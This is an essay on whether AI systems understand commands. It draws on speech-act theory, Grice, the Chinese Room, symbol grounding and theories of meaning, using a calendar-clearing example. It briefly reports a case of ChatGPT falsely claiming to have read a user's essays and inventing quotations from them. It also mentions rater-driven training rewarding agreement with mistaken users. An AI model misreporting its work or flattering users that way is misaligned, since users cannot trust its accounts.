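# Whether AI Systems Understand Commands, and What Happens to an Instruction When It Becomes Mathematics

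## What a command asks for, and four senses of understanding it

People now give many artificial intelligence systems typed or spoken instructions in ordinary language, and the systems respond by writing an answer, editing a file, booking a ticket or sending a message. These systems usually rely on a language model, a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how developers first adjust the network's numerical weights to improve its predictions on a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. They then train it further on sample requests and replies, and on replies that people have ranked, so that it answers a request instead of just continuing it. Each stage adjusts the weights to raise or lower a number called the training objective, which developers define before anyone uses the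 system.

This raises two questions. The first is whether such a system understands an instruction as a human assistant would. The second is how much of an instruction is kept, and what is changed or lost, when somebody turns it into a quantity for a machine to increase. Both depend on what a command is, a subject that philosophers of language took up in the 1950s and 1960s.

### Commands and the direction of fit

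A command, or instruction, is an utterance that tells someone to do something. It is one kind of speech act, something people do by speaking. In *How To Do Things with Words*, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three acts that a speaker can perform in one utterance. Suppose a man says "Shoot her!" Saying those words, with "shoot" meaning shoot and "her" referring to a particular woman, is the locutionary act. In saying them, he also orders, urges or advises the hearer to shoot, which is the illocutionary act. If the hearer then shoots, the speaker has also performed the perlocutionary act of getting him to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012), this distinction is now close to canonical. For commands, the difference between the second and third acts matters most, because an order is complete once the hearer has understood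 it, whether or not anyone obeys.

Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, sorted illocutionary acts into five kinds and placed commands among the directives, which are attempts by a speaker to get a hearer to do something. Requests, pleas and invitations are directives too. So are questions, since a question is an attempt to get an answer. He wrote the structure of a directive as

! ↑ W (H does A)

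where the exclamation mark stands for the attempt, W for the want that the speaker expresses, and the bracket for the content, that hearer H does some future action A. The arrow stands for what he called direction of fit, and he explained it with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife. A detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the door the two lists are identical, but the shopper was supposed to make his purchases match his list and the detective was supposed to make his list match the purchases. The difference shows when something goes wrong. If the detective wrote "bacon" and the man in fact bought pork chops, the detective can cross out one word and write the other. The shopper who came home with pork chops cannot put things right by editing the list.

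The same test works on software. Suppose an agent, a system that can take actions as well as produce text, writes "Friday afternoon cleared" in its log while three entries for that afternoon are still in the calendar. The line is false, and deleting it would correct the log, but the agent would still have to clear the calendar to carry out the command.

A statement is true when its words fit the world, while a command is satisfied when the world comes to fit its words. But the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Searle, John (1932–)* (1998) explains that in Searle's general theory, a speech act takes its conditions of satisfaction from those of the matching state of mind, which for a command is a want. So what the world has to fit might be either the command's words or the want behind them, and the two can differ.

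It also matters who is speaking. Searle observes that if a general asks a private to clean up the room, that is in all likelihood an order, but if the private asks the general, it is a suggestion or a request. An agent that reads its owner's email will find many imperative sentences from people with no authority to give it orders. Permission differs from a command, since permitting an action is not, strictly, trying to get anyone to do it. A command to clear a calendar presumably authorizes the agent to move entries in it, but the wording doesn't specify how much further the authorization extends.

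### What the words say and what the speaker means

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts with two people talking about a friend who works in a bank. One asks how the friend is doing, and the other replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. In the last remark, the speaker says only that the friend has not been to prison, but he may mean that the friend is the sort to give in to temptation. Grice called this unspoken content an implicature.

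Hearers work out what a speaker means from what the speaker says by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, or contributing what the purpose of the conversation calls for at that point. Grice divided this into expectations about quantity (enough information and no more), quality (truth), relation (relevance) and manner (clarity). For example, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. Her remark would be irrelevant unless she thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so the driver concludes that she does think so. A hearer reaches such conclusions using the conventional meaning of the words, the assumption of cooperation, the context and background knowledge, and assumes that the speaker has all of these available too.

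Grice built this scheme for exchanges of information, but he thought that too narrow and wanted it to cover "influencing or directing the actions of others" as well. His comparisons are close to commands. A man mending a car who needs four screws expects his helper to hand him four, and a cook who needs sugar does not expect salt. Commands are also often not phrased as imperatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes the everyday case in which a speaker asks a question and the hearer infers a request.

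Suppose a manager tells her assistant, "Clear my Friday afternoon, I need to finish the report." She has two meetings with colleagues and a medical appointment on her calendar that afternoon. The assistant may be a person or an AI agent with access to her calendar and email.

The literal content of the command is that Friday afternoon should have nothing in it. Even establishing this takes some context. Grice points out that someone who hears "He is in the grip of a vice", and knows English but not the context, cannot fully identify what the speaker has said, because he doesn't know who "he" is, what moment the remark concerns, or whether the vice is a bad habit or a tool. The assistant likewise has to work out whose calendar "my" refers to, which Friday is meant, and that "clear" means "empty" rather than "approve". If it gets all of this right and deletes the three entries, it has fully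 satisfied the literal content.

Her intent is what she means the assistant to do, including what she left unsaid. She wants it to move the two meetings to other times and tell the people involved, though she mentioned neither step. A hearer who assumes her request is sensible can work out both, because a calendar entry represents an arrangement with other people, who will still turn up if nobody tells them.

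The second half of her sentence, "I need to finish the report," is a statement rather than a directive, and has the detective's direction of fit. It does not mention calendars, but a hearer who expects relevance takes it as the reason for the first half and so learns the purpose, which is time to write. The purpose can change what the assistant ought to do. If one of the meetings is a call with the colleague who has the figures for the report, the assistant should at least ask before moving it. But the purpose cannot replace the command. An assistant that left the calendar alone and drafted the report itself might serve the manager's further goal, but it would not have done what she told it to do.

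She would almost certainly want to keep the medical appointment. Grice noted that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause. "Clear my Friday afternoon, including the doctor" makes sense, so the exception for the doctor is not part of what the original words say. Whether she *meant* the exception is harder to decide. On Grice's definition, a speaker implicates something only if she thinks the hearer can work it out. If she had forgotten the appointment, she had no such thought, and the exception depends on what she would say if someone reminded her. The specification gap, the difference between what an instruction states and what doing the task properly requires, can therefore include things that were in neither the speaker's words nor her mind.

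### Grasping a command and acting on it

We still need an account of what it takes to understand the manager. *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts* (Strawson, 1964) extends Grice's earlier analysis of what a speaker means to cover what the hearer must understand. On Grice's analysis, a speaker means something by an utterance when she intends to produce some response in the hearer, intends the hearer to recognize that intention, and intends this recognition to be at least part of the hearer's reason for responding. Strawson thought these three intentions were not enough. Someone could have all three while planting fake evidence in front of a person who believes he is watching unobserved, and nobody would call that telling him something. So Strawson added a fourth, that the speaker intends the hearer to recognize the second intention too. To understand an utterance, the hearer must recognize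 the intentions the speaker really has, but need not respond as she wanted.

Together with Austin's distinction between ordering someone to do something and getting him to do it, this means that "following instructions" can refer to several different things. The assistant may *grasp* the Friday command, meaning that it identifies what the manager wants it to do. It may *accept* the command, meaning that the command now determines what it tries to do. It may *carry out* the command. Or the afternoon may end up clear by *coincidence*, because both colleagues fell ill and the clinic rang to rebook.

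These can easily occur separately. An assistant that says it won't move a meeting with the auditors has grasped the command and declined it. One that agrees and then finds the calendar locked has accepted the command without carrying it out. In the coincidence case, the calendar matches the command just as if someone had obeyed it, even though nobody needed to hear it.

Some machine responses to commands are hard to classify because they fall between coincidence and obedience. A short script might look for "clear" near the name of a day and empty the calendar for that day. The manager's words cause the result, so it isn't a coincidence. But nothing in the script amounts to recognizing what she intended, and it will delete the doctor's appointment along with everything else. Millière and Buckner report a roughly similar dispute over language models, in which one camp credits the models with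 human-like capacities and the other attributes their successes to shallow pattern matching.

The same distinctions limit what an experiment can establish. A refusal is no evidence that a system failed to grasp a command, and compliance is weak evidence that it succeeded if the script would have complied too. In some experiments, a system's reward, a number it is trained or set to increase, rises when it does something other than what it was instructed to do. These experiments mainly show what governs the system's actions, because a system that pursues the reward may still have grasped the instruction. Mathematical results about objectives concern an earlier step, whether the quantity that someone gives the system to pursue contains what the command asked for.

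### Four senses of understanding

"Grasp" still needs to be explained. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for comparing accounts of grasping without endorsing any of them. Its first requirement is that anyone who asks whether a system S understands a target T should specify both. In the Friday case, T might be the word "clear", the manager's intent, or the manager herself. S might be a trained model on its own or the same model with access to her calendar. The choice of S matters because a model without the calendar cannot find out about the medical appointment, however well it handles English.

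They then describe two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of observations and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes the formula d = 0.5 × g × t², so for two seconds it gives about 19.6 metres. The formula leaves out air friction, and on one assessment EQUATION gets 76% of the answers right while LOOK-UP gets 83%. A "Dr Benchmark" may conclude that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply because it scores higher. A "Dr Decode" may choose EQUATION because its workings capture something about how things fall that the table leaves implicit at best. The two scientists agree on every fact but disagree about whether understanding consists in a good score or the score is only a sign of it. The Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book, draws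 on a similar distrust of mere retrieval.

Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding consists in what a system has inside it. EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time, and LOOK-UP does not. To understand the Friday command, a system would need internal states that distinguish a meeting it can move from an appointment it should leave alone, and that connect the empty afternoon with writing the report. Researchers look for such states with probes, simple classifiers that test whether a given piece of information can be read from a network's internal activity. Chen and colleagues give an encouraging case, in which probes of a language model trained on legal move sequences from the board game Othello recovered the state of the board. They also give a discouraging one, in which a system trained on taxi routes predicted routes well, but its predictions implied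 a street map with impossible streets.

A system can also contain information that it does not use. Someone who constantly misapplies Newton's law of gravitation does not seem to understand it, even if a scan found the law encoded in his brain. Millière and Buckner therefore count an internal state as a representation only if it reliably carries the information and the system uses that information in what it does. A probe tests only the first condition. To test the second, researchers change the internal activity directly, which is known as steering, and see whether behaviour changes with it. If they erased whatever marks the doctor's appointment as fixed, and the agent then began to delete such appointments, that would be fairly good evidence that it had been using that information.

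An ability-based account looks only at what the system can do, so its verdict depends on which abilities count. LOOK-UP can give the distance for any time in its table, but only EQUATION can give it for a time the table lacks. Chen and colleagues note that AI researchers, too, commonly treat a failure to generalize as a failure to understand. Similar tests for the Friday command would vary the case, for example by replacing the doctor with a child's school concert or phrasing the request as a question. Another test could change the reason from finishing the report to catching a train, so that there would no longer be special grounds for keeping the call about the figures. A system with the ability should act differently when, and only when, the change matters. Controlled tests of behaviour provide this kind of evidence, and reports from systems in use add to it under less controlled conditions.

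It is hard to know how much ability to infer from this evidence. EQUATION does well in a vacuum, but that may show an understanding of falling objects in general or only of medium-sized ones falling where there is no air. Millière and Buckner warn that a model may succeed because the test items, or very similar ones, appeared in its training text. A model may also fail because of some feature of the test unrelated to the ability being tested.

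Some philosophers add an etiological requirement, that the right internals or abilities must also have the right causal history. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". On this view, the label concerns strawberries because the training pictures in that class were of strawberries and the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind. LOOK-UP may meet this requirement fairly well. If its entries come from real measurements, it has a direct connection to real falling objects, though to a narrow range of them. A language model is connected to Fridays and reports through the writing of people who had both. Whether such an indirect connection is enough is a question for philosophical argument about reference, and test scores have little bearing on it. The requirement matters more when the target is a person. Suppose two managers have the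 same habits and the same calendars, and an agent has worked for only one of them. Its internal state would be identical if it had worked for the other, yet it is somewhat tempting to say that it understands only the manager it has dealt with.

The remaining requirement is phenomenological, meaning that the system must have certain conscious experiences. It best fits understanding between people, such as knowing what grief is to someone who is grieving, and it does not readily settle the cases of LOOK-UP and EQUATION. It seems far too strong for a command to reschedule two meetings. Having felt the pressure of a deadline may help a human assistant see why the afternoon matters, but Chen and colleagues find it plausible that experience, where it is needed, causes understanding rather than constitutes it. They also note that there is no widely accepted account of conscious experience or of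 how to measure it. Neither behavioural tests nor probes can currently show whether a system meets this requirement.

Chen and colleagues suggest that performance may matter most when people use an AI system as a tool, which favours the ability-based account. The manager uses her assistant this way. She needs it to get this Friday right, and also the odd week next spring when her calendar lists the doctor's appointment only by the clinic's name. Nobody can test every such calendar in advance. So even if she only wants ability from the system, she has a reason to care how it works inside, because knowing how it reached the right answer in tested cases is some guide to what it will do in untested ones.

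## Arguments over whether a machine can grasp what words mean

If the manager's assistant is an AI agent, some philosophers and linguists would say that it doesn't understand her, even if it handles every Friday anyone tests it on. They argue that a machine of this kind cannot understand words at all. Several of their arguments concern the sentences a machine produces. With a command, a person supplies the words and the machine only has to understand them, so some of the arguments are much weaker when applied to commands.

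### The Chinese Room

Searle published the best-known of these arguments in 1980, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He was responding to some researchers' claims that programs understood short stories because they could answer questions about details the stories left out. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A program could answer that the man had not eaten the hamburger, although this is not stated in the story.

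Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing that, unknown to him, contain a story, some background information and a list of questions. He uses an English rule book to work out which characters to send back, identifying them only by their shapes. The rules are so good that readers outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's.

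Searle does everything a computer would do in running the program, but he doesn't understand any Chinese. He concludes that running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese, and that a computer with nothing except the program doesn't understand it either. The same would hold if one of the sheets contained an instruction, in Chinese, to clear someone's Friday afternoon. He could send out characters that led a clerk to empty the calendar without learning that there was a calendar.

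Searle discussed several objections in the same paper. According to one, the systems reply, the man is only one component, like a computer's processor, which nobody expects to understand stories. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rule book and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the steps in his head, so that he contained the entire system, and still not understand Chinese.

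This answer assumes that if a system inside a person understood something, the person would understand it too. Defenders of the systems reply deny that. They can say that the memorized program would be a separate set of mental capacities, which shares the man's head but has almost no contact with his own. He would say in English that he understands no Chinese and write in Chinese that he does, and it isn't obvious why the English answer should settle the matter. This seems to show that the man's ignorance is poor evidence that the whole system doesn't understand, though it gives no positive reason to think that it does. In a language model, the man corresponds to a chip doing arithmetic, and people who say that the model understands don't mean that the chip does.

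Supporters of the robot reply agree that the room doesn't understand, but they think this is because it is isolated from the world. If the computer were inside a robot with cameras and limbs, they argue, its symbols would be connected with the things it sees and handles. Searle answered that a camera would only send more symbols into the room. The man wouldn't know that they came from a camera, or that some of the symbols he sent out were moving an arm. Searle also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply has given up the claim he was attacking, that running the right program is enough for understanding. Many people are happy to give up that claim, but they then have to say what sort of connection with the world a system needs. An agent that can read and edit a real calendar has some connection of this kind, although everything it learns about the calendar still reaches it as text.

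### Learning meaning from text alone

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. Millière and Buckner explain it with a dictionary. Someone who looks up an unknown word finds other words, and if those are unknown too, looking them up leads only to more words, never to a thing in the world. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position, since it learns which pieces of text tend to follow which others but has no contact with what they stand for.

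The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller turned this into an argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They treated meaning as a relation between the form of an expression, such as its marks or sounds, and the intent a speaker uses it to convey. Understanding an expression then means recovering the intent from the form, which is roughly what the assistant has to do with the manager's request.

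They illustrated the argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, and after a long time it can predict how B will respond to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It manages the small talk. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends full instructions for building one, and asks B to try it and report back. The octopus can only send the sort of thing B used to say, like "Cool idea, great job!", and A may be satisfied with that. Later a bear attacks A, and she urgently asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks she has, but the octopus has nothing useful to tell her.

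Bender and Koller conclude that a system exposed only to form cannot learn meaning, because nothing in the form shows what it is related to. The catapult message is a good test of this because it is a set of instructions. The octopus could not carry out the instructions, since it lives underwater without ropes or nails. A prisoner in a bare cell couldn't either, but he would know what A was asking for. Bender and Koller claim that the octopus lacks even this understanding. Given a workshop, it still wouldn't know what to pick up, because it has never connected the words "rope" and "coconut" with ropes and coconuts.

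The bear was supposed to expose the octopus's lack of understanding, since a pleasantry doesn't help A there. It is less clear whether the same test would expose a language model. The octopus has overheard only two people, whereas a large model has processed many accounts of animals, sticks and improvised weapons, and could probably suggest something sensible. Bender and Koller can consistently reply that a sensible suggestion wouldn't show that the model knows what a stick is. But if a useful answer would be no evidence of understanding, it is hard to see why the octopus's useless answer should be evidence that it doesn't understand.

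Bender has also proposed a version with a human learner, which the Spanish-language article *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) compares to the Chinese Room. Someone who knows no Thai, not even the alphabet, is shut in a library of Thai books with unlimited time. She might learn from the patterns to produce suitable responses, but Bender thinks she would never really understand Thai. Many readers will agree, but our sense of what a person could learn from a library is based on ordinary lifetimes and may be a bad guide to what unlimited reading would do.

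One reply to Bender and Koller is that training text is more than form. In a 2024 paper, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen drew on the externalist theory of reference, developed by the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. On this theory, a name refers to someone because a chain of uses leads back to the occasion when that person received the name, whatever the present speaker knows. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, adapt one of Mandelkern and Linzen's examples. Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her teacher, her claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. The words in a model's training text have similar histories of use, so Mandelkern and Linzen think the model's words can refer in the same way,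 provided that the model counts as part of the community that uses them.

The usual objection rests on Kripke's requirement that a person who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. If someone hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark, her use of it no longer refers to the emperor. It's doubtful that a model has such an intention. Millière and Buckner report two responses to this objection. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of the intention, because developers build it to continue past patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can pass reference on.

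If one of these answers works, inherited reference may answer the charge that the model's words are about nothing, but grasping a command takes much more than reference. Lucy refers to Peano even though her only belief about him is false, and she doesn't understand much about him. Similarly, an agent's words might refer to the manager's medical appointment even if the agent had no idea that appointments involve other people's time.

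Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a more demanding kind of grounding, which depends on how developers train a model. They start from the idea that a state represents something if it has the function of tracking it, and that it gets this function from a history of selection. This allows for mistakes, since a frog's brain state can represent flies even though a bee sometimes triggers it, if evolution kept the state because it helped frogs catch flies. Learning to predict text selects for states that track text, which seems to be the wrong kind of history for representing the world. But developers then train models on human judgments of their answers, and people partly judge whether answers are true. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this later training can select internal states for getting the facts right, which would give those states the function of representing the world. If they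 are correct, the camera and body that the robot reply calls for are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

How far this works depends on what the raters reward. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite findings that non-expert raters often prefer an answer that convincingly supports a mistaken user to one that disappoints them. Training on such ratings selects partly for truth and partly for agreeing with the user, and these may conflict. So the theory allows that models can represent the world, but it doesn't show that any particular state in a particular model does.

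Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill question whether meaning requires contact with the things words refer to. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" both have meanings, though nobody can point to a perpetual motion machine. On their view, a word gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, and text contains plenty of evidence about those roles. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that structure by itself is not enough. The rules for the word "and" have the same pattern as an electronic gate that lets a signal through only when both inputs are on, yet the gate's operation has no meaning. They argue that a system following this pattern expresses "and" only if the things it joins already have content, so conceptual roles alone cannot create meaning.

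### Whether meaning requires intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions. They claim that language models have no such intentions, and that everything the models output is therefore, strictly speaking, meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the claim about intentions with an example. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her hearers will naturally suppose that she is talking about sports equipment, and on that reading her sentence is true. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat the word meant, despite her hearers' interpretation. They also find this dependence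 on intention in pronouns, in words such as "tall", and in words that vary between dialects, such as "boot". They think the point holds for all words, since any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages.

The intentions they have in mind can be simple. Sita doesn't need to think about what she is doing with the word "bat", as long as her concept of the animal leads her to say it. Their reasons for denying that models have even these simple intentions vary in quality. One is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about, but this is true only of the first step. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the network then updates each vector, layer by layer, using the surrounding text. Stone and Stojnić describe how training gives "racket" one sort of vector when it appears near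 "tennis" and another when it appears near "din", and they cite evidence that models distinguish word senses in this way.

A better argument starts from an imagined community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If their text had exactly the same statistics as ours, a model trained on it would have the same weights and produce the same outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models respond to statistics and not to meaning. An externalist can accept the example but conclude instead that the model's outputs would mean what the speakers of English* mean by them, because the words have a different history, just as Lucy's word refers to Peano because of facts Lucy doesn't know.

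Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why people learn so much from meaningless text. They compare such text to an ant's trail that happens to spell out a sentence in the sand. A passer-by who reads the trail is pretending, perhaps without noticing, that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the result ersatz meaning and accept that reading a model's outputs this way often leads people to true beliefs.

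Stone and Stojnić frame the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, output is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Stone and Stojnić agree with them that chatbots probably have no communicative intentions, but think that meaningful output does not require them, even when a person produces it.

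Stone and Stojnić draw their evidence largely from cases in which people say things they didn't intend. Suppose a man means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but by a slip of the tongue says "rats" instead. He has said something false about rats, and would lose the point in a quiz, even though he never intended to use that word. In their view, he used the word "rats" because his language system selected an item that a chain of earlier uses connects to the coining of that word. The same account explains the case of Sita, who selected the word for the animal. A model also selects items, using patterns it acquired from people's words, so in their view the model's words have their ordinary meanings.

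In another of Stone and Stojnić's cases, Dr. X wants the nurse to give Mary, in Room 9, her medication at six o'clock. He looks at his watch, which shows four, points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago, so the nurse gives the medication to Jane at seven. Stone and Stojnić think the nurse can fairly claim to have followed Dr. X's instructions, though he had something else in mind. In this report's terms, the nurse satisfied the instruction's literal content but missed its intent. If meaning had to match intention closely, Dr. X's words would have had no meaning, which neither he nor the nurse would accept.

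These cases show fairly convincingly that a particular utterance can mean something its speaker did not intend. They are less clearly relevant to a speaker that never intends anything. Dr. X and the man in the quiz are competent speakers whose intentions usually fit their words, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye could insist that a slip has a meaning only against that background. Stone and Stojnić answer with the example of a chess computer, whose outputs count as moves because its designers made it act in accordance with the rules, even though it doesn't follow them intentionally. The disagreement is therefore about whether the intentions that sustain a language must belong to whatever produces the words, or whether it is enough that other people have them.

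### Being told something, as opposed to saying it

Most of this dispute does not apply to commands, because the person giving the command has whatever intentions a theory of meaning could require. When the manager types her request, she means "empty" by "clear", and the word has that meaning before the agent does anything with it. So even if meaning requires intentions, the command is meaningful despite the agent's lack of them.

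The claim that models lack the right internal states could still count against the agent, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply it to hearing as well as speaking. They imagine asking Sita how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. She connects the names with the places, remembers which train goes where, and answers. A language model, they say, has no memories of Jackson Heights to consult, only stored information about which pieces of text occur together. They would presumably say the same of the manager's Friday. Thought experiments about ambiguous words can't establish this claim, because it concerns what is inside a trained network, but measurements inside models could count for or against it.

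Stone and Stojnić's defence of chatbots gives the agent no more help. They leave aside whether a chatbot itself means anything by its sentences, and they describe meaningful output as a low bar. In one of their examples, from 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent, and gave it links to them. It praised the essays, and when she asked if it was really reading them, it answered that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines that it said had stuck with it. She had not written those lines, and the system had not retrieved the essays. Stone and Stojnić argue that its sentences must have had their ordinary meanings, since otherwise nobody could call them false. On that argument, its replies were meaningful even though it had not done the reading she asked for.

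Conversely, an agent may understand a request very well without producing any sentences that could be called meaningful or meaningless. For example, it might move the right two meetings, leave the doctor's appointment unchanged and report nothing.

### Beliefs and intentions that explain behaviour

People usually explain a human assistant's actions by what she believed and wanted. For example, she moved the meetings because she wanted to free the manager's afternoon and believed that the doctor could not wait. Some philosophers, called interpretationists, hold that if such explanations work well enough for a system, it really has those beliefs and desires. Others, called representationalists, also require the system to have internal states that stand for things and help cause its actions in the right way.

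Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models meet the standards of either group. They consider five conditions that philosophers have placed on internal representation. The states must carry information, the system must use that information, and the states must take part in reasoning of a familiar kind, share some structure with what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy all five, drawing partly on probes of the Othello model. They are much less sure that models have desires or intentions. To have these, a system must be disposed to act in ways that promote its goals, and they doubt that the outputs of language models are stable enough to be best explained by goals. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive.

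Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make a far bolder argument. They start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT answers questions, and conclude that it must have the beliefs and intentions that answering involves, since nobody can coherently accept that it answers while denying that it has them. Stone and Stojnić object that they do not explain what a communicative intention would be in a system whose workings we largely know. The argument may also assume its conclusion, because a sceptic who doubts that ChatGPT has beliefs will probably say that it answers questions only in the sense that a search engine does.

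Any such explanation has a serious problem if the agent's behavior is unstable. Suppose an agent moves the two meetings when the manager writes "clear my Friday afternoon" and deletes all three entries when she writes "free up my Friday afternoon". Saying that it wanted different things in the two cases would explain nothing, and we would do better to look for what in the wording made the difference. If it handled dozens of phrasings and calendars sensibly, it would be much more useful to say that it wanted to free her time. The script that looks for the word "clear" is perfectly stable, but anyone who can see its one rule can predict everything it does, so talk of what it wants adds nothing.

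Intentions raise a further difficulty because they involve more than having a goal. Stone and Stojnić draw on the theory that intending something means committing to it, and so no longer considering conflicting options, even ones that might have turned out better. This is close to what it means to accept a command. An assistant who has agreed to clear the afternoon doesn't reconsider each time another use for the afternoon comes up. Developers train chatbots to choose whatever output scores highest, and Stone and Stojnić doubt that such choices commit a system to anything. Their doubt seems reasonable, but it rests on how the system was trained, and a system trained for high scores might still have learned to stick to plans if doing so scored well.

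### Whether understanding needs consciousness

Searle's argument depends on the man looking into his own mind and finding no understanding of Chinese there. This suggests that he may be missing a kind of experience, the sense that the words are meaningful. Searle later argued that a state can be mental only if it is capable of becoming conscious. Anyone who accepts this and applies it to understanding can argue that current language models don't understand words because they aren't conscious. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that these models are unlikely to be conscious. Some hold that consciousness depends on the processes of living bodies. Others think that a machine could be conscious, but that current models lack features that leading theories require, such as feedback loops that maintain internal states and a "global workspace"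 that combines information from different parts of the system.

The public is less sceptical. Millière and Buckner cite a survey in which 67% of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, with more frequent users attributing more. The survey is good evidence of how people react to fluent text, but it provides hardly any about ChatGPT itself.

Much of ordinary understanding is unconscious, which seems to weaken the case for requiring consciousness. People choose words, work out grammar and settle which "bat" someone means without being aware of doing so. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who set a high standard for meaning, require only implicit intentions and beliefs, and allow that some of these may be inaccessible to consciousness. A driver who brakes when her passenger shouts "Stop!" has surely understood him, and it is doubtful that her experience of the word contributed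 to that understanding.

Consciousness would not be enough either. The man in the Chinese Room is conscious, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. If a language model turned out to have experiences, that alone would not show that it grasped the manager's request, because it might, like the man, be aware of a stream of symbols but not of what they stand for. Its experiences would have to be about her meetings and her afternoon, and explaining how they could be would still require an answer to the grounding problem. Feeling that one understands also doesn't guarantee understanding, since people can feel sure they have understood a stranger's directions and then set off the wrong way.

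### The training objective and the trained system

Several of the arguments above infer what a model can do from how developers train it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye do so openly. They say that language models are "trained to predict tokens", the small units into which software divides text, and that any implicit beliefs models might have are about how tokens go together. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it.

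One objection is that the argument gets the facts wrong, because it overlooks the training that comes after prediction. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that the later stages are more prediction on more specialized data. This fairly describes training on sample replies, but it fits training on people's rankings rather poorly, because a ranking records which answer is better, not which text comes next.

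The other mistake, even if developers trained only for prediction, is to treat the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Millière and Buckner draw an analogy with natural selection, which shaped human beings by favouring whatever left more descendants. Nobody infers from this that people only reproduce, or that they cannot do algebra. We can know what training rewarded without knowing what the system had to develop to earn the reward. A model trained only to predict text may, for example, come to translate between languages.

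The same point also weakens hasty claims on the other side. If a model's training objective doesn't limit it to predicting text, then training it to follow instructions doesn't guarantee that it learned to follow them. It might have learned something that only usually coincides with following them. Similarly, a system trained to increase a reward isn't necessarily pursuing the reward.

Exposing the fallacy removes an argument against machine understanding but doesn't provide an argument for it. Millière and Buckner take seriously the view that models mostly interpolate between training examples, because small changes to a problem's wording or structure can make their performance collapse. They also accept some arguments based on a model's design, since mathematical results can show that certain networks cannot compute certain things unless they are built or run differently. But for most of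 the abilities relevant to commands, they think researchers have to examine the trained system itself.

### How researchers divide

In a 2022 survey, researchers who work on language processing split evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer survey about intelligence, with 303 complete responses collected between November 2024 and January 2025 from researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience, linguistics and other fields. About 71% disagreed that current systems based on language models are intelligent, and about 60% disagreed that future systems built on similar technology will be.

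Scepticism varied with experience and field. About 77% of senior researchers disagreed that current systems are intelligent, while about 56% of students agreed that they are. Computational linguists were among the most sceptical, with about 86% disagreeing. When respondents picked the intelligent entries from a list of living things and machines, language models ranked between ants and amoebas. Systems that act as agents were picked slightly less often than those that don't.

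The answers about understanding were much more favourable. Højer and colleagues also asked which abilities current systems lack. More than half of respondents chose reasoning, generalization and adaptability, but only about a third chose understanding. The researchers found this surprising because many respondents came from fields where people have often argued that models rely on surface patterns. They took it as a sign that opinion has shifted since 2022.

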